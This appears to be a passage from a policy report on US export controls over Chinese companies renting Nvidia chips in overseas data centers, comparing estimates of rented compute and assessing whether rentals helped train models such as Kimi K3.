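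The November rule shows how slowly a legal cutoff can take effect. BIS's review became public in August 2026. Existing operators have until February 17, 2027 to obtain a license or end access above the threshold, according to *SemiAnalysis* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's summary of that consultancy's work. Chinese tenants therefore had about six months' warning and knew the deadline for the last three.

Three months is long enough to train a large model. In that time, the cluster that ByteDance and Aolani planned for Malaysia could perform almost three times the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, running at 40 percent of its peak speed. INF Tech's much smaller cluster in Jakarta could repeat the training of DeepSeek's V3 about five times.

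A customer can transfer a finished model out of the data center in minutes. Developers also save copies throughout training in case a machine fails, and a customer that regularly sent these copies to China would lose only the work done since the last transfer if it lost access. A provider could block large downloads, but the customer is paying to obtain the model, so the provider would have to block them without warning and in breach of an ordinary contract.

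A cutoff can still do lasting damage. It stops the next training run and the experiments that lead up to it, and it ends any service the tenant runs for users from the same data center. Models become outdated quickly, so a developer that loses most of its computing power will probably fall behind within a year or two. Revocable access therefore gives Washington some leverage if it wants to slow Chinese AI over several years, but a cutoff would come too late if Washington discovered that a Chinese company had just trained a dangerous model.

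Renting looks safer than selling because a chip in Shanghai cannot be recalled, but it looks worse than providing no advanced chips at all, which is what most supporters of restriction want. Renting and buying are partly interchangeable, and Tang and Tran point out that Chinese companies may buy more hardware if cloud access tightens while they can still obtain some chips. The Select Committee cites reports that more than 400,000 H200s could reach Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance under the new licenses. A government that restricts rentals while approving those sales may shift some computing to China, where it can no longer cut off access.

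The committee avoids this problem because it wants to restrict both. It asks Congress to limit sales according to what China's own factories can mass-produce.

### Whether host countries would switch to Chinese chips

Tan expects host governments to object that cloud controls cost them revenue and extend American authority over infrastructure in their countries. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32 percent of operating data center capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has known Chinese owners or tenants, and that the share exceeds 45 percent in Malaysia and Thailand. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the regional figure would reach 63 percent. These figures include Chinese-owned ordinary data centers, so they overstate how much of the region's business depends on renting restricted chips to Chinese companies.

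The damage after November extended beyond Chinese tenants. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia*, Nvidia reportedly stopped server shipments to all four countries while it worked out how to comply. SemiAnalysis, as cited by AIAIAI.FYI, put the AI cloud business that customers or providers delayed or canceled after the rule at $12.58 billion. Delayed business may return, so the figure is an upper limit on the lasting loss.

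Some analysts warn that such costs will drive operators to Chinese chips. Tan explains that customer checks make American chips more expensive to own, and that a region that stops using them might also turn away from American technical standards and data rules. He notes that the market for rented data center space may grow 42 percent faster in Southeast Asia than in the rest of the world over the next five to seven years.

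China could not supply that market in 2026. According to the Select Committee, US officials estimated that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. The committee considers Huawei's Ascend 910C roughly comparable to an H100, so a year's output would match about two clusters of the size that ByteDance and Aolani planned. Garcia Herrero puts Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590 some 55 to 75 percent below an H100. On her figures, 200,000 chips would equal 50,000 to 90,000 H100s, or at most one such cluster.

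China's production of AI chips was growing, but probably not fast enough to create a surplus for export. Tang and Tran cite researchers who thought the H200 policy would let China buy just under a million of those chips. They put that at more than twice the number of comparable chips that China's factories were expected to make in 2026, which implies fewer than half a million. Chinese companies were themselves short of computing power. The committee says China had almost no domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory, which advanced AI chips need. Garcia Herrero says AI chips compete with phone and car chips for manufacturing capacity at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer.

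An operator that obtained Chinese chips would also need customers for them. It could rent them to Chinese companies, but its American, Singaporean or Indonesian customers would mostly want chips that run their CUDA software. In the short run, an operator that lost its Chinese tenants would more likely leave space empty or look for an American tenant than buy Chinese chips, since the November rule lets American companies bring chips to these countries without the new country license.

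The longer-term version of the argument, that a restriction may encourage China to build the factories it lacks, is harder to dismiss. Rhodium estimated how the ratio of computing power installed in the United States to computing power available to Chinese firms would change under two policies. In the first, Washington routes Chinese rentals through American hyperscalers. In the second, it enforces a ban on unlicensed rentals, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licenses. The figures below show the ratio under each policy.

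| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentals through US hyperscalers | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

The case against restriction is strongest if enforcement itself causes Chinese chip production to grow quickly. Rhodium estimates that the American lead in 2030 would be the same under strict enforcement with fast Chinese growth as under open access with slow growth. Strict enforcement would give the United States a larger lead in 2027, but China would enter the 2030s with a much stronger chip industry. If Beijing is already building factories as fast as it can, enforcement would not speed up Chinese production. Tang and Tran lean toward that view because H200 sales did not appear to slow China's plans. The strict enforcement scenario also combines three policies, so restricting rentals alone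 would have a smaller effect than the table suggests.

### Positions in between

Moolenaar and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced the Cloud Security Act in June 2026. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) explains that the bill would let American cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Gottheimer said that it would stop adversaries from "simply renting what they can't buy", but it contains no ban. Its practical value is legal clarity, because trade groups had worried in 2024 that a US law on customers' data might prevent such reports. The bill would make little difference to a Malaysian operator, and an American operator could choose not to look for misuse.

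Others would restrict only the largest users. Members of Tang and Tran's working group discussed a "tiered cloud", in which Blackwell chips would come with strict customer checks and limits on location, while older chips, and chips for routine work, would remain easier to rent. They thought this was "quite doable" for exported chips but more complicated for chips in the United States.

A tenant can get around a threshold by dividing its work. Several members noted that if a developer can split a sensitive job across about ten clusters, regulators need to set the threshold about ten times lower than the job they want to catch. A lower threshold also covers universities and start-ups, and finding linked accounts requires providers to collect more information about lawful customers. Other members replied that frontier training uses so much more computing than ordinary work that a well-chosen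 threshold could still spare most users.

BIS set a low threshold in November, equal to about 760 H100s. At 40 percent of peak speed, a cluster of that size would take about four months to repeat the training of DeepSeek's V3, and about ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations. The limit therefore allows research and small models, but a company would need dozens of data centers, each below the limit, to assemble a frontier cluster. Garcia Herrero thinks the threshold covers almost any AI data center.

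Nvidia's 51 percent quota for non-Chinese customers was another compromise. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes the reaction that it would "definitely hurt business". By limiting how much an operator depended on Chinese customers, the quota might have made the operator more willing to cut them off.

Rhodium's first policy, routing rentals through American hyperscalers, would address more of the objections. The US government can monitor American providers more easily and can order them to end a rental. But China would keep access to the chips, so the policy would not satisfy anyone who wants to slow its developers. Chinese companies would also have to accept the surveillance risk that Tan thinks they tried to avoid. They might do so only if they could no longer get smuggled chips or use non-American clouds, so Rhodium treats closing both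 routes as a precondition.

Finally, Washington could have held a restriction in reserve. Tan describes cloud controls as a lever that the government can pull only once, so using them early might waste them on a small gain. But while the government waits, Chinese companies train more models, and as China makes more chips of its own, the threat of losing rented ones weakens. Tan thinks the United States will eventually need some restriction if it keeps trying to limit China's access to frontier AI. Waiting therefore makes sense only if the government can recognize the right moment and act within weeks, which BIS did not manage in 2026.

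### The facts in dispute

Some of these disagreements are about values or predictions, but three depend on facts about the years before the rule.

The two sides disagree about how much computing power Chinese companies rented abroad. If most tenants were as small as INF Tech, a broad ban would have major drawbacks and little benefit. If rented chips made up a large share of the computing power available to Chinese companies, a ban would have a larger effect, but it would also give Beijing more reason to retaliate.

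They also disagree about whether rentals helped China's leading models. The Select Committee says China could not have a competitive AI industry without a combination of Western supplies, including rented chips. But Chinese developers might have produced similar models with licensed chips, domestic chips and more efficient methods, in which case a ban would have delayed them only slightly.

Legal leasing may also have fed smuggling. *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026) reports that BIS cited an "unacceptable risk of diversion" when it imposed license requirements on the five countries. If operators used leases as cover for sending chips to China, opponents of restrictions could no longer say that rented chips stayed abroad. But Tang and Tran warn that tighter cloud rules may increase smuggling, because a company that can no longer rent chips has more reason to buy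 them illegally.

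## How much of China's AI compute was rented abroad

Chinese companies were renting roughly 700,000 to 1 million H100-equivalents abroad in early 2026, according to the most detailed estimates. That would be a little over a third of the computing power available to them. Nobody has published a measured total, and the evidence would also fit a share of a quarter or a half.

Cloud providers bill for the chips, so they could narrow the range, but they have not. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American providers what share of their computing served companies headquartered in China, and none would say. BIS also gave no figure when it announced the November rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026).

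### Counting the chips

In April 2026, Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk added up four groups of AI chips and estimated that Chinese companies could use the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s in total.

| How Chinese companies got the chips | Median, in H100-equivalents | Range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Sellers' financial filings |
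| Smuggled into China | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | Extrapolation from reported cases |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | Chipmakers' reports and Epoch AI's data |
| Rented remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | Reported deals, plus an allowance for unreported ones |

Nearly half of the legal purchases are H20s. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million of them, but each counts as only 0.15 of an H100. Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made total. For smuggling in 2024, Zakaria used a median estimate of 140,000 chips from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) and counted each as one H100. He added his own estimate of 312,000 H100-equivalents for 2025.

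Zakaria estimated how many chips were rented with a Monte Carlo simulation. The computer picks a random value for each uncertain input from a range the researcher finds plausible, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. Zakaria ran 200,000 rounds for his smuggling estimate. The median is the middle result, and the spread of the results gives the range.

For rented chips, Zakaria mostly used estimated ranges for the sizes of particular clusters. The range was narrow for INF Tech's cluster in Jakarta and wide for Oracle's Johor cluster for ByteDance. Zakaria also set ranges for Tencent's and Alibaba's projects in Southeast Asia, and used tender documents and press reports to set ranges for data centers in the United States, Europe and the rest of Asia.

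Zakaria then multiplied the result to allow for undiscovered deals. The multiplier was uncertain, so the simulation drew it from a range too. He published its values with his code and not in the article, but another estimate gives a rough idea of the multiplier's size. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) put reported rentals at about 670,000 H100-equivalents. If Zakaria's known deals came to a similar total, his multiplier averaged about 1.5, and roughly a third of his estimate of one million H100-equivalents came from unreported deals.

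Some allowance like this is necessary because rental contracts are private and reporters find only some of them, but there is no good way to choose its size. Zakaria had heard many stories of Chinese customers pressing neoclouds for capacity but did not know how many neoclouds had agreed. Journalists are also more likely to find one 30,000-chip cluster than thirty clusters of 1,000 chips, so the known deals may be a poor guide to the unknown ones.

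Overcounting is also a risk. Zakaria considered the possible size of each cluster, and some of the largest, such as ByteDance's cluster with Aolani, were still mostly plans. An estimate that includes such projects is closer to the capacity Chinese companies had arranged to rent than to what they were using in April.

### The rented share

By Zakaria's median estimates, rented chips made up 36 percent of the computing power available to Chinese companies. With the other three groups held at their medians, the low and high ends of the rented estimate give shares of 25 and 50 percent.

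Zakaria gives a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million for the total, which he could also have reached by adding up the low ends and the high ends of the four estimates. That range is probably too wide, because the four estimates are unlikely to be all too high or all too low unless their errors are closely related. The range for the rented share has a different problem, because a low count of rented chips could coincide with a high count of smuggled ones.

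The number of Chinese-made chips is also in doubt. Zakaria counts 1.25 million Huawei chips produced since early 2024, while US officials thought Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. The figures cover different periods but are still hard to reconcile. If Huawei made fewer chips than Zakaria counts, the rented share would be higher.

The rented share would fall if smugglers brought in more chips than Zakaria thinks. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say in *No Red Flags*, an article for the consultancy SemiAnalysis, that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. If none of that power went to cooling, it could run about 1.2 million H100-equivalents if the chips were all Hopper, or about 2.2 million if they were all Blackwell. But comparing this figure, from late 2026, with Zakaria's April figure for rentals understates the rented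 share, because Chinese companies also signed more leases during the year.

Estimates of China's AI compute depend about as much on the unit of measurement as on the chip counts. H20s run trained models so well that each can reasonably be counted as a whole H100 for inference. For training large models, it makes more sense to leave out H20s and most Chinese-made chips. Smuggling estimates also vary with the measure used. In CNAS's median estimates, smuggled chips made up 6 percent of the inference capacity China acquired in 2024 and 10 percent of the training capacity.

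| Assumption, with everything else at Zakaria's medians | Rented share |
|---|---|
| No change | 36% |
| 600,000 H100-equivalents rented | 25% |
| 1.8 million rented | 50% |
| Rented chips at their low end, the other three groups at their high ends | 17% |
| Rented chips at their high end, the other three groups at their low ends | 61% |
| Half as many Huawei chips | 41% |
| 1.2 to 2.2 million H100-equivalents smuggled | 22 to 29% |
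| Each H20 counted as one H100 | 25% |
| H20s, AMD's equivalent chip and all Chinese-made chips left out | about 60% |

The last row is probably an overstatement, since some Chinese developers train models on Huawei chips. But renting clearly supplied a larger share of China's training capacity than of its inference capacity.

An official Chinese figure allows a partial check on Zakaria's estimate that the chips inside China equal 1.8 million H100s. A ChinaTalk reader pointed to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, which put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. Chinese officials usually quote this statistic in 16-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 performs about one petaflop, so the official total would equal about 1.6 million H100s. Replacing Zakaria's figure with the official one puts the rented share at 39 percent. If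 the speech meant 8-bit arithmetic, the official total would be half as large and the rented share would be 56 percent.

Two omissions from Zakaria's count make little difference or partly offset other errors. He left out the H200s that Washington began licensing in December 2025. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that only about 40,000 of them had entered mainland China by November. Adding them would lower the rented share by half a percentage point. Zakaria also did not subtract worn-out chips. Most of those would be older chips in China, so removing them would raise the share slightly.

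### Working backward from demand

The day after Zakaria's article appeared, his colleague Nick Corvino published a second estimate in ChinaTalk. He estimated how much work Chinese AI systems did and how many chips that work required, rather than counting chips.

Corvino began with inference and estimated that chatbots, business software, video generation, surveillance and other uses would keep 237,000 H100s busy around the clock. The largest category was business customers who use models through their own software, at about 50,000 H100s. He derived that figure from OpenAI's disclosures about its heaviest users, rough guesses about other American companies, and an assumption that Chinese demand was 40 percent of American demand. He was least confident in his estimate of 45,000 H100s for a category that includes government surveillance and military uses. He estimated that 300 million casual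 chatbot users needed only about 1,000 H100s.

Chips that serve users sit idle at night and between requests, so Corvino assumed they were in use 55 percent of the time. That raised the number needed for inference to 431,000.

For training, he started from the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3 and added 50 percent, because he thought Chinese developers had reason to understate how much computing they used. He then estimated how many such runs, failed runs and experiments China's developers carried out in a year, which gave a total of 298 million H100-hours. If a training cluster is active for four months a year and works 80 percent of that time, each chip supplies 2,336 hours a year, so the work requires about 128,000 chips.

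Inference and training together need about 558,000 H100-equivalents. Corvino considered this the minimum, because companies also hold chips that are in transit, awaiting installation, idle between training runs or in reserve. He assumed that only 20 percent of the fleet was in use at any moment, so he divided 558,000 by 0.2 to get a total of 2.8 million.

Corvino and Zakaria did not share their totals until both had finished, so neither adjusted his number to fit the other's. The match is some evidence that the total is the right order of magnitude. But Corvino took the 20 percent figure from conversations and from ranges others had proposed, and he considered anything from 10 to 30 percent plausible. His total would have been 5.6 million at 10 percent and 1.9 million at 30 percent.

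The match is much weaker evidence about renting, because Corvino estimated the whole fleet and not who owned it. If Chinese companies had rented nothing, the fleet would be the 1.8 million H100-equivalents in Zakaria's other three groups, and Corvino's 558,000 would be 31 percent of it, barely outside his plausible range. If they had rented another 1.8 million, the figure would be 15 percent, well inside the range. The demand estimate is therefore consistent with almost any amount of renting that Zakaria considered, and nearly consistent with no renting at all.

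Corvino's 20 percent utilization rate may also be too low for rented chips. Many of his reasons for idle capacity apply to chips that a company has bought but not yet put to use. A tenant usually starts paying when the chips are ready, so it has less reason to leave them idle. If rented chips were in use 50 percent of the time and owned ones 20 percent, Corvino's 558,000 and Zakaria's count of owned chips would together imply only about 390,000 rented H100-equivalents. The 50 percent is only an illustration, but the estimate depends heavily on utilization rates that nobody has measured.

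### Why the published figures differ

King's range for rented computing power runs from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower figure is the total of the rentals that companies and journalists had reported by May 2026, while the upper figure is all the computing power that anyone could have rented commercially. Because the two figures measure different things, the wide range does not necessarily mean that King's estimate is far less certain than Zakaria's.

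King calculated the upper figure by starting with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips supplied worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that do not offer cloud services left about 16 million. Subtracting the data centers reserved for leading American AI developers left about 11 million, and sorting through the smaller buyers reduced this to 9 million. Chinese companies could have rented all 9 million only if the providers had no other commercial customers. King considers 670,000 more likely if the reports are accurate.

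Zakaria's median is about 50 percent higher than King's lower figure of 670,000, but the two imply nearly the same share. King writes that even modest rentals could be "boosting" China's computing power by over 60 percent. If that refers to the 670,000, China owned about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, compared with 1.8 million in Zakaria's count. A 60 percent increase would make rented chips 37.5 percent of the total, close to Zakaria's 36 percent.

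King expresses the amount rented as an increase in compute, which is easy to confuse with a share. Zakaria's estimate of a 36 percent share is equivalent to a 56 percent increase.

Grunewald estimated in November 2026 that smuggled and rented chips together "probably make up almost half" of China's AI computing power. Zakaria's medians give 52 percent for the same two groups. If smuggled chips made up 16 percent, as in Zakaria's count, Grunewald's figure would leave about 30 percent for rented ones.

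Combining the two groups is useful because outsiders cannot always tell which group a chip belongs in. An operator such as Megaspeed may be renting out some of its chips in Malaysia while others have gone to China. Putting those chips in the wrong group changes the rented share but not the combined share.

Epoch AI found smuggling allegations covering almost 300,000 diverted or missing H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. That equals a quarter of the computing power China had legally imported or made itself, which was about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Because that total leaves out rented chips, the quarter cannot be added to estimates of the rented share.

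| Estimate | Date | Result | Method | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, supply | April 2026 | 1.03 million rented, or 36% | Simulation of reported deals, with a multiplier for others | 2.8 million bought, smuggled, made and rented |
| ChinaTalk, demand | April 2026 | 2.8 million in all, no rented figure | Workloads divided by assumed utilization | Not a share |
| King, lower figure | May 2026 | 670,000 rented | Sum of reported rentals | Apparently about 1.1 million owned by China |
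| King, upper figure | May 2026 | 9 million available to rent | Chips sold, minus those off the rental market | 20 million supplied worldwide |
| Grunewald | November 2026 | Almost half, smuggled and rented combined | Analyst's estimate | China's AI computing power, including both groups |
| Epoch AI | Data to end of 2025 | Almost 300,000 smuggled or missing, equal to a quarter | Database of allegations | About 1.2 million imported legally or made in China |

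These estimates share sources, so they are not fully independent. Zakaria and King both rely on Epoch AI's chip data and on many of the same press reports. Grunewald co-wrote the CNAS smuggling estimate that Zakaria used for 2024, and Epoch AI also used parts of it. If the press missed a large deal, or reported a plan that was never carried out, several of the estimates would be wrong in the same direction.

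### Leases and contracts that came to light later

The leases in Southeast Asia, Japan, Norway and Australia whose sizes are public total between 320,000 and 580,000 H100-equivalents, not counting Oracle's Johor cluster for ByteDance. More than half of this comes from Tencent's lease from Oracle and Alibaba's contracts with Megaspeed. The details of both became public only after April, which supports Zakaria's decision to allow for undiscovered deals. But the two deals can't simply be added to his estimate of a million, because he had already included ranges for Tencent's and Alibaba's projects and multiplied the total to cover what he had missed.

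Nscale shows how much a single operator's known business can grow. Its share-listing documents disclosed a little over 2,000 chips for ByteDance in Norway. The Financial Times later reported that Nscale had about $3 billion in leases with Chinese companies (summarized in AIAIAI.FYI, *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms*, 2026). The leases include 6,000 GB300 chips in Indonesia for Tencent. At the $80,000 per chip that Tencent agreed to pay in Japan, $3 billion would rent about 37,500 chips, roughly eighteen times the number in Norway.

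Contracts and plans make up most of these totals, and there is less evidence of installed chips. The largest physical count comes from Nvidia's audit of Megaspeed in late 2025. According to Grunewald, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, and Nvidia's auditors found about 86,000 of them. Megaspeed rented its servers to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, so this is reasonable evidence for roughly 100,000 rented H100-equivalents at one operator. However, two of the eight data center operators Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers, so the evidence is not conclusive.

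SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion in AI cloud business delayed or canceled in response to the November rule, AIAIAI.FYI reports. At the prices in Tencent's two large leases, that would pay for 157,000 to 180,000 chips, or between 180,000 and 450,000 H100-equivalents, depending on the type of chip.

That amount is a poor measure of what Chinese companies were already renting. Much of the business was probably for future capacity, and some may have involved other customers, since Nvidia reportedly stopped server shipments to four entire countries. The amount also leaves out existing leases that continued because operators had until February 2027 to get a license. But a rule aimed at Chinese tenants probably could not have disrupted so much business if most of those tenants had been as small as INF Tech.

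Nanos and colleagues add that operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips. An operator with plenty of other customers would have little reason to sell. The reports suggest that some operators depended heavily on Chinese companies, but don't indicate how many chips those operators owned.

### The records that would settle the question

A reliable answer would require a list of the chips in each data center on a given date, the ultimate parent of each tenant, and the number of hours each tenant used the chips. The date matters because chips ordered in March may not become a working cluster until the following year. The ultimate parent matters because Spring and Apex are Singaporean companies on paper. Hours of use would distinguish chips a company had only reserved from those training or running its models.

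Providers have most of this information in their billing systems. Nvidia may have some too, because it could hardly enforce its 51 percent quota for non-Chinese customers without asking partners who their customers were. If the partners answered truthfully, matching their answers with Nvidia's delivery records would show how many of the chips in Johor served Chinese companies.

ChinaTalk recommends adopting the customer-identification rule that the Biden administration proposed in January 2024 and requiring Nvidia to tell the government who uses neocloud chips in Southeast Asia. The Nvidia requirement would account for most of the effect, because the 2024 proposal would have exempted most operators in Southeast Asia.

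*US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that BIS started collecting information in 2026 and in August was mapping how Chinese AI companies rented Nvidia chips overseas. BIS should learn more under the November rule, because license applications should show how much computing power each data center provides to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster notes that exporters must also report shipments to American-owned data centers in the five newly restricted countries, though those reports may not identify the tenants.

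The applications will still undercount the rentals that existed before the rule. Operators that drop their Chinese customers by February or stay below the rule's threshold have no reason to apply. The rule also does not cover data centers in the United States.

Even if better lease records gave an exact figure for rentals, the rented share of China's AI compute would remain uncertain until someone also established how many chips Huawei had made and how many had been smuggled in. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that estimates of the country's total data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. Its own count, built up from more than 1,000 facilities, is over 24 gigawatts, but that includes ordinary data centers and so sets only a loose limit on the number of AI chips. Zakaria expects filings from Chinese chipmakers that plan to sell shares to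 improve the count of domestic chips.

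## Whether rented chips mattered for China's leading models

Rented chips probably helped to train Alibaba's and ByteDance's recent models, but nobody has published proof that a particular leading Chinese model was trained in a foreign data center. The best-known case is Kimi K3, a Moonshot model that a White House official linked to chips in Thailand. A company could have trained most of the Chinese models whose size is public using a lease as small as INF Tech's, but Chinese companies also owned enough chips at home to train them.

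### Kimi K3 and the chips in Thailand

Moonshot AI released K3 around July 16, 2026. Its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that trails only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in overall performance. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) also puts K3 very near the frontier at release. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work by AI agents, only Fable 5 scored higher than K3.

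On July 22, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with GB300 chips and said it "has accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models", according to Stan (2026), in *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*. The quoted sentence does not mention K3, and "likely" suggests that Kratsios was inferring what the chips were for. Li (2026), in *Kimi K3 under fire, Part 1*, says the US government was investigating whether Moonshot trained K3 on GB300s outside China.

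Press accounts of Kratsios's post mention no operator, number of chips or dates, so outsiders cannot check the claim. He may have had intelligence he could not publish.

Buying the servers would have breached US export rules, but renting them from a Thai company generally would not have, although Stan describes the conduct as a breach. Stanciuc reports that Kratsios had not coordinated his post with the Commerce Department, whose enforcement staff began their review of overseas rentals a few days later.

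Moonshot did not respond to Stan's request for comment, and it did not say in its launch announcement which chips it used to train K3. It did say that it ran some tests on H20s and others on Hopper chips and another vendor's processors. Tom's Hardware infers from this that Moonshot relied on export-grade Nvidia chips and a second supplier. The tests are weak evidence about training, because a company can train and test a model on different chips.

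Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian responded the day after the post, according to Caijing. He credited China's progress to technological self-reliance and international cooperation, and objected to Washington politicizing trade and technology. In Caijing's account, he neither confirmed nor denied that Moonshot had used chips in Thailand. The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026) also reports that China insisted its AI industry had advanced independently.

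Kratsios also accused Moonshot of copying from Anthropic's Fable model. That accusation is separate from the chips, since Moonshot could have trained in either Beijing or Thailand, with or without copying Fable's answers.

### Other Chinese models

The evidence for Alibaba and ByteDance is less specific. The Financial Times and Tan described training in Southeast Asia, and several data center professionals told Caijing that many Chinese AI companies had settled on the same practice. None of these accounts links a particular version of Qwen or Doubao to a data center and a training period, so they are better evidence of a general practice than of how any one model was trained.

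DeepSeek has said it trained V3 on H800s, and *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's technical report on K3's predecessor, reports using the same chip. Chinese companies could legally buy H800s until late 2023, so at least two of China's best models before 2026 did not need Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia. But companies have more reason to disclose legal purchases than rentals that Washington may restrict, so these disclosures probably make renting look rarer than it was.

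### What a single lease could train

Tan doubts that individual leases were large enough to matter much and considers INF Tech's Jakarta cluster orders of magnitude too small to train a new frontier model.

The cluster's 32 racks have a combined peak speed of 5,760 petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic. Chips never sustain their peak through a whole training run, because they spend time waiting for data and for one another. At 40 percent of peak, the cluster would perform about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, or 1.8 × 10²⁵ in 90 days. DeepSeek's published chip-hours imply that V3's training ran at about a third of the chips' 16-bit peak. At that rate, INF Tech's cluster would perform 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days.

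The table compares this with the main training runs of several models, again at 40 percent of peak. The figures for the Chinese models are based on the usual six operations per active parameter per token. K3 has 104 billion active parameters, according to Moonshot AI's model card. Its number of training tokens is assumed to be 20 to 40 trillion, since K2 used 15.5 trillion. Meta published the figure for Llama 3.1, while the figure for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, is an outside estimate.

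| Model | Released | Operations | Time on INF Tech's cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 15 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 17 days |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 24 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1.2 to 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 63 to 125 days |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | about 6 months |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | nearly 7 years |

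Tan is roughly right if "frontier" means the largest American models. Training Grok 4 took about 28 times as much computation as INF Tech's cluster could do in 90 days, and the best American models of 2026 probably took more, though their developers do not publish the figures. But he is wrong if he means that such a lease could not produce a leading Chinese model. The cluster could have trained V3, K2 and Qwen3-235B one after another in under two months. It might even have trained K3 within 90 days, if Moonshot used no more than about 29 trillion tokens.

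Clusters of this size are normal for such work. *Dion3* (2026), a paper on training algorithms, models a Kimi K2 run on a hypothetical cluster of 2,048 H100s. At 40 percent of peak throughput, the cluster would complete the run in about six weeks.

The table leaves out a lot of work, though. Developers run many experiments before the main training run, and some runs fail. After the main run, they train the model further by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and learns from the results. A company that wanted to develop K3 entirely on rented chips would have needed more than one lease like INF Tech's, or a longer one.

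The larger leases would easily have provided enough computing power to train a leading model. In a little over five months, the 36,000 chips that ByteDance and Aolani planned for Malaysia could supply as much computing power as Grok 4's training is estimated to have used.

### Latency and data rules

Latency, which ChinaTalk considered an obstacle to large-scale training abroad, barely affects a run inside one data center. An engineer in Beijing who starts a training run in Thailand might wait an extra 25 milliseconds for the command to arrive. The run then continues for weeks without another command, and the chips could keep working even if the connection failed for an hour.

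Delay between chips is far more serious. K3 has 92 layers in which it sends each token to 16 of 896 specialized subnetworks, called experts. Developers spread the experts over many chips, so each of these layers has to send data to other chips and collect the results, once when the model makes its predictions and again when training calculates how to correct them. That makes 368 trips. If every trip ran between Thailand and Beijing, a batch of tokens would spend more than nine seconds in transit. Inside one data center, where a trip takes well under a thousandth of a second, the total is a fraction of a second.

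A training run split between countries would also need a very fast connection. K2's developers updated its trillion parameters after every 67 million tokens, which a cluster like INF Tech's would process in about six seconds. Sending one full set of updates, at two bytes per parameter, over a 100-gigabit-per-second line would take 160 seconds.

ChinaTalk's remark is therefore correct if it means that a company could not combine all the chips rented in Malaysia, Indonesia and Japan into one giant cluster, but no Chinese model in the table needed such a cluster.

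The reader who disputed the remark thought latency was not the main obstacle to serving most users from abroad either, and saw Chinese restrictions on exporting user data as the likelier barrier to training overseas. Those restrictions may have kept some of the final training in China, but they were not a reason to keep the main training run there, because public text and code provide most of its data. Developers can generate data for the later stages. For K2, Moonshot built a system that produced artificial examples of AI agents using tools, then used reinforcement learning in real and simulated environments.

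### Chips at home, better methods and copying

K3 needed little enough computing to make small leases look powerful, but this also weakens the case that Chinese developers needed to rent chips. If the chips ran at 40 percent of peak speed, K3's main run would have taken 90 days on roughly 4,000 to 8,000 H800s. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies bought about 116,000 H800s before BIS stopped the sales, so the run would have used 3 to 7 percent of that total.

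Those H800s belonged to many companies, and Moonshot may not have had enough of its own to spare. Within about 48 hours of the launch, demand approached the limit of Moonshot's clusters and the company stopped accepting new subscribers, according to Li Yutong (2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议：并非蒸馏复刻现有模型* ("Kimi K3 takes off and Moonshot responds to the controversy: it is not a distilled copy of existing models"). Experts told Caijing that China had plenty of low-end and mid-range computing power but was still short of the high-end kind needed to train very large models, and that this was the main reason some companies went abroad. Renting could thus have sped up a company's work even if no single model depended on it, for instance by freeing chips in China to serve users.

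Chinese-made chips were becoming a more realistic alternative. Caijing reports that the supercomputer maker Sugon opened a cluster of 100,000 Chinese chips in July 2026, too late for use in training K3.

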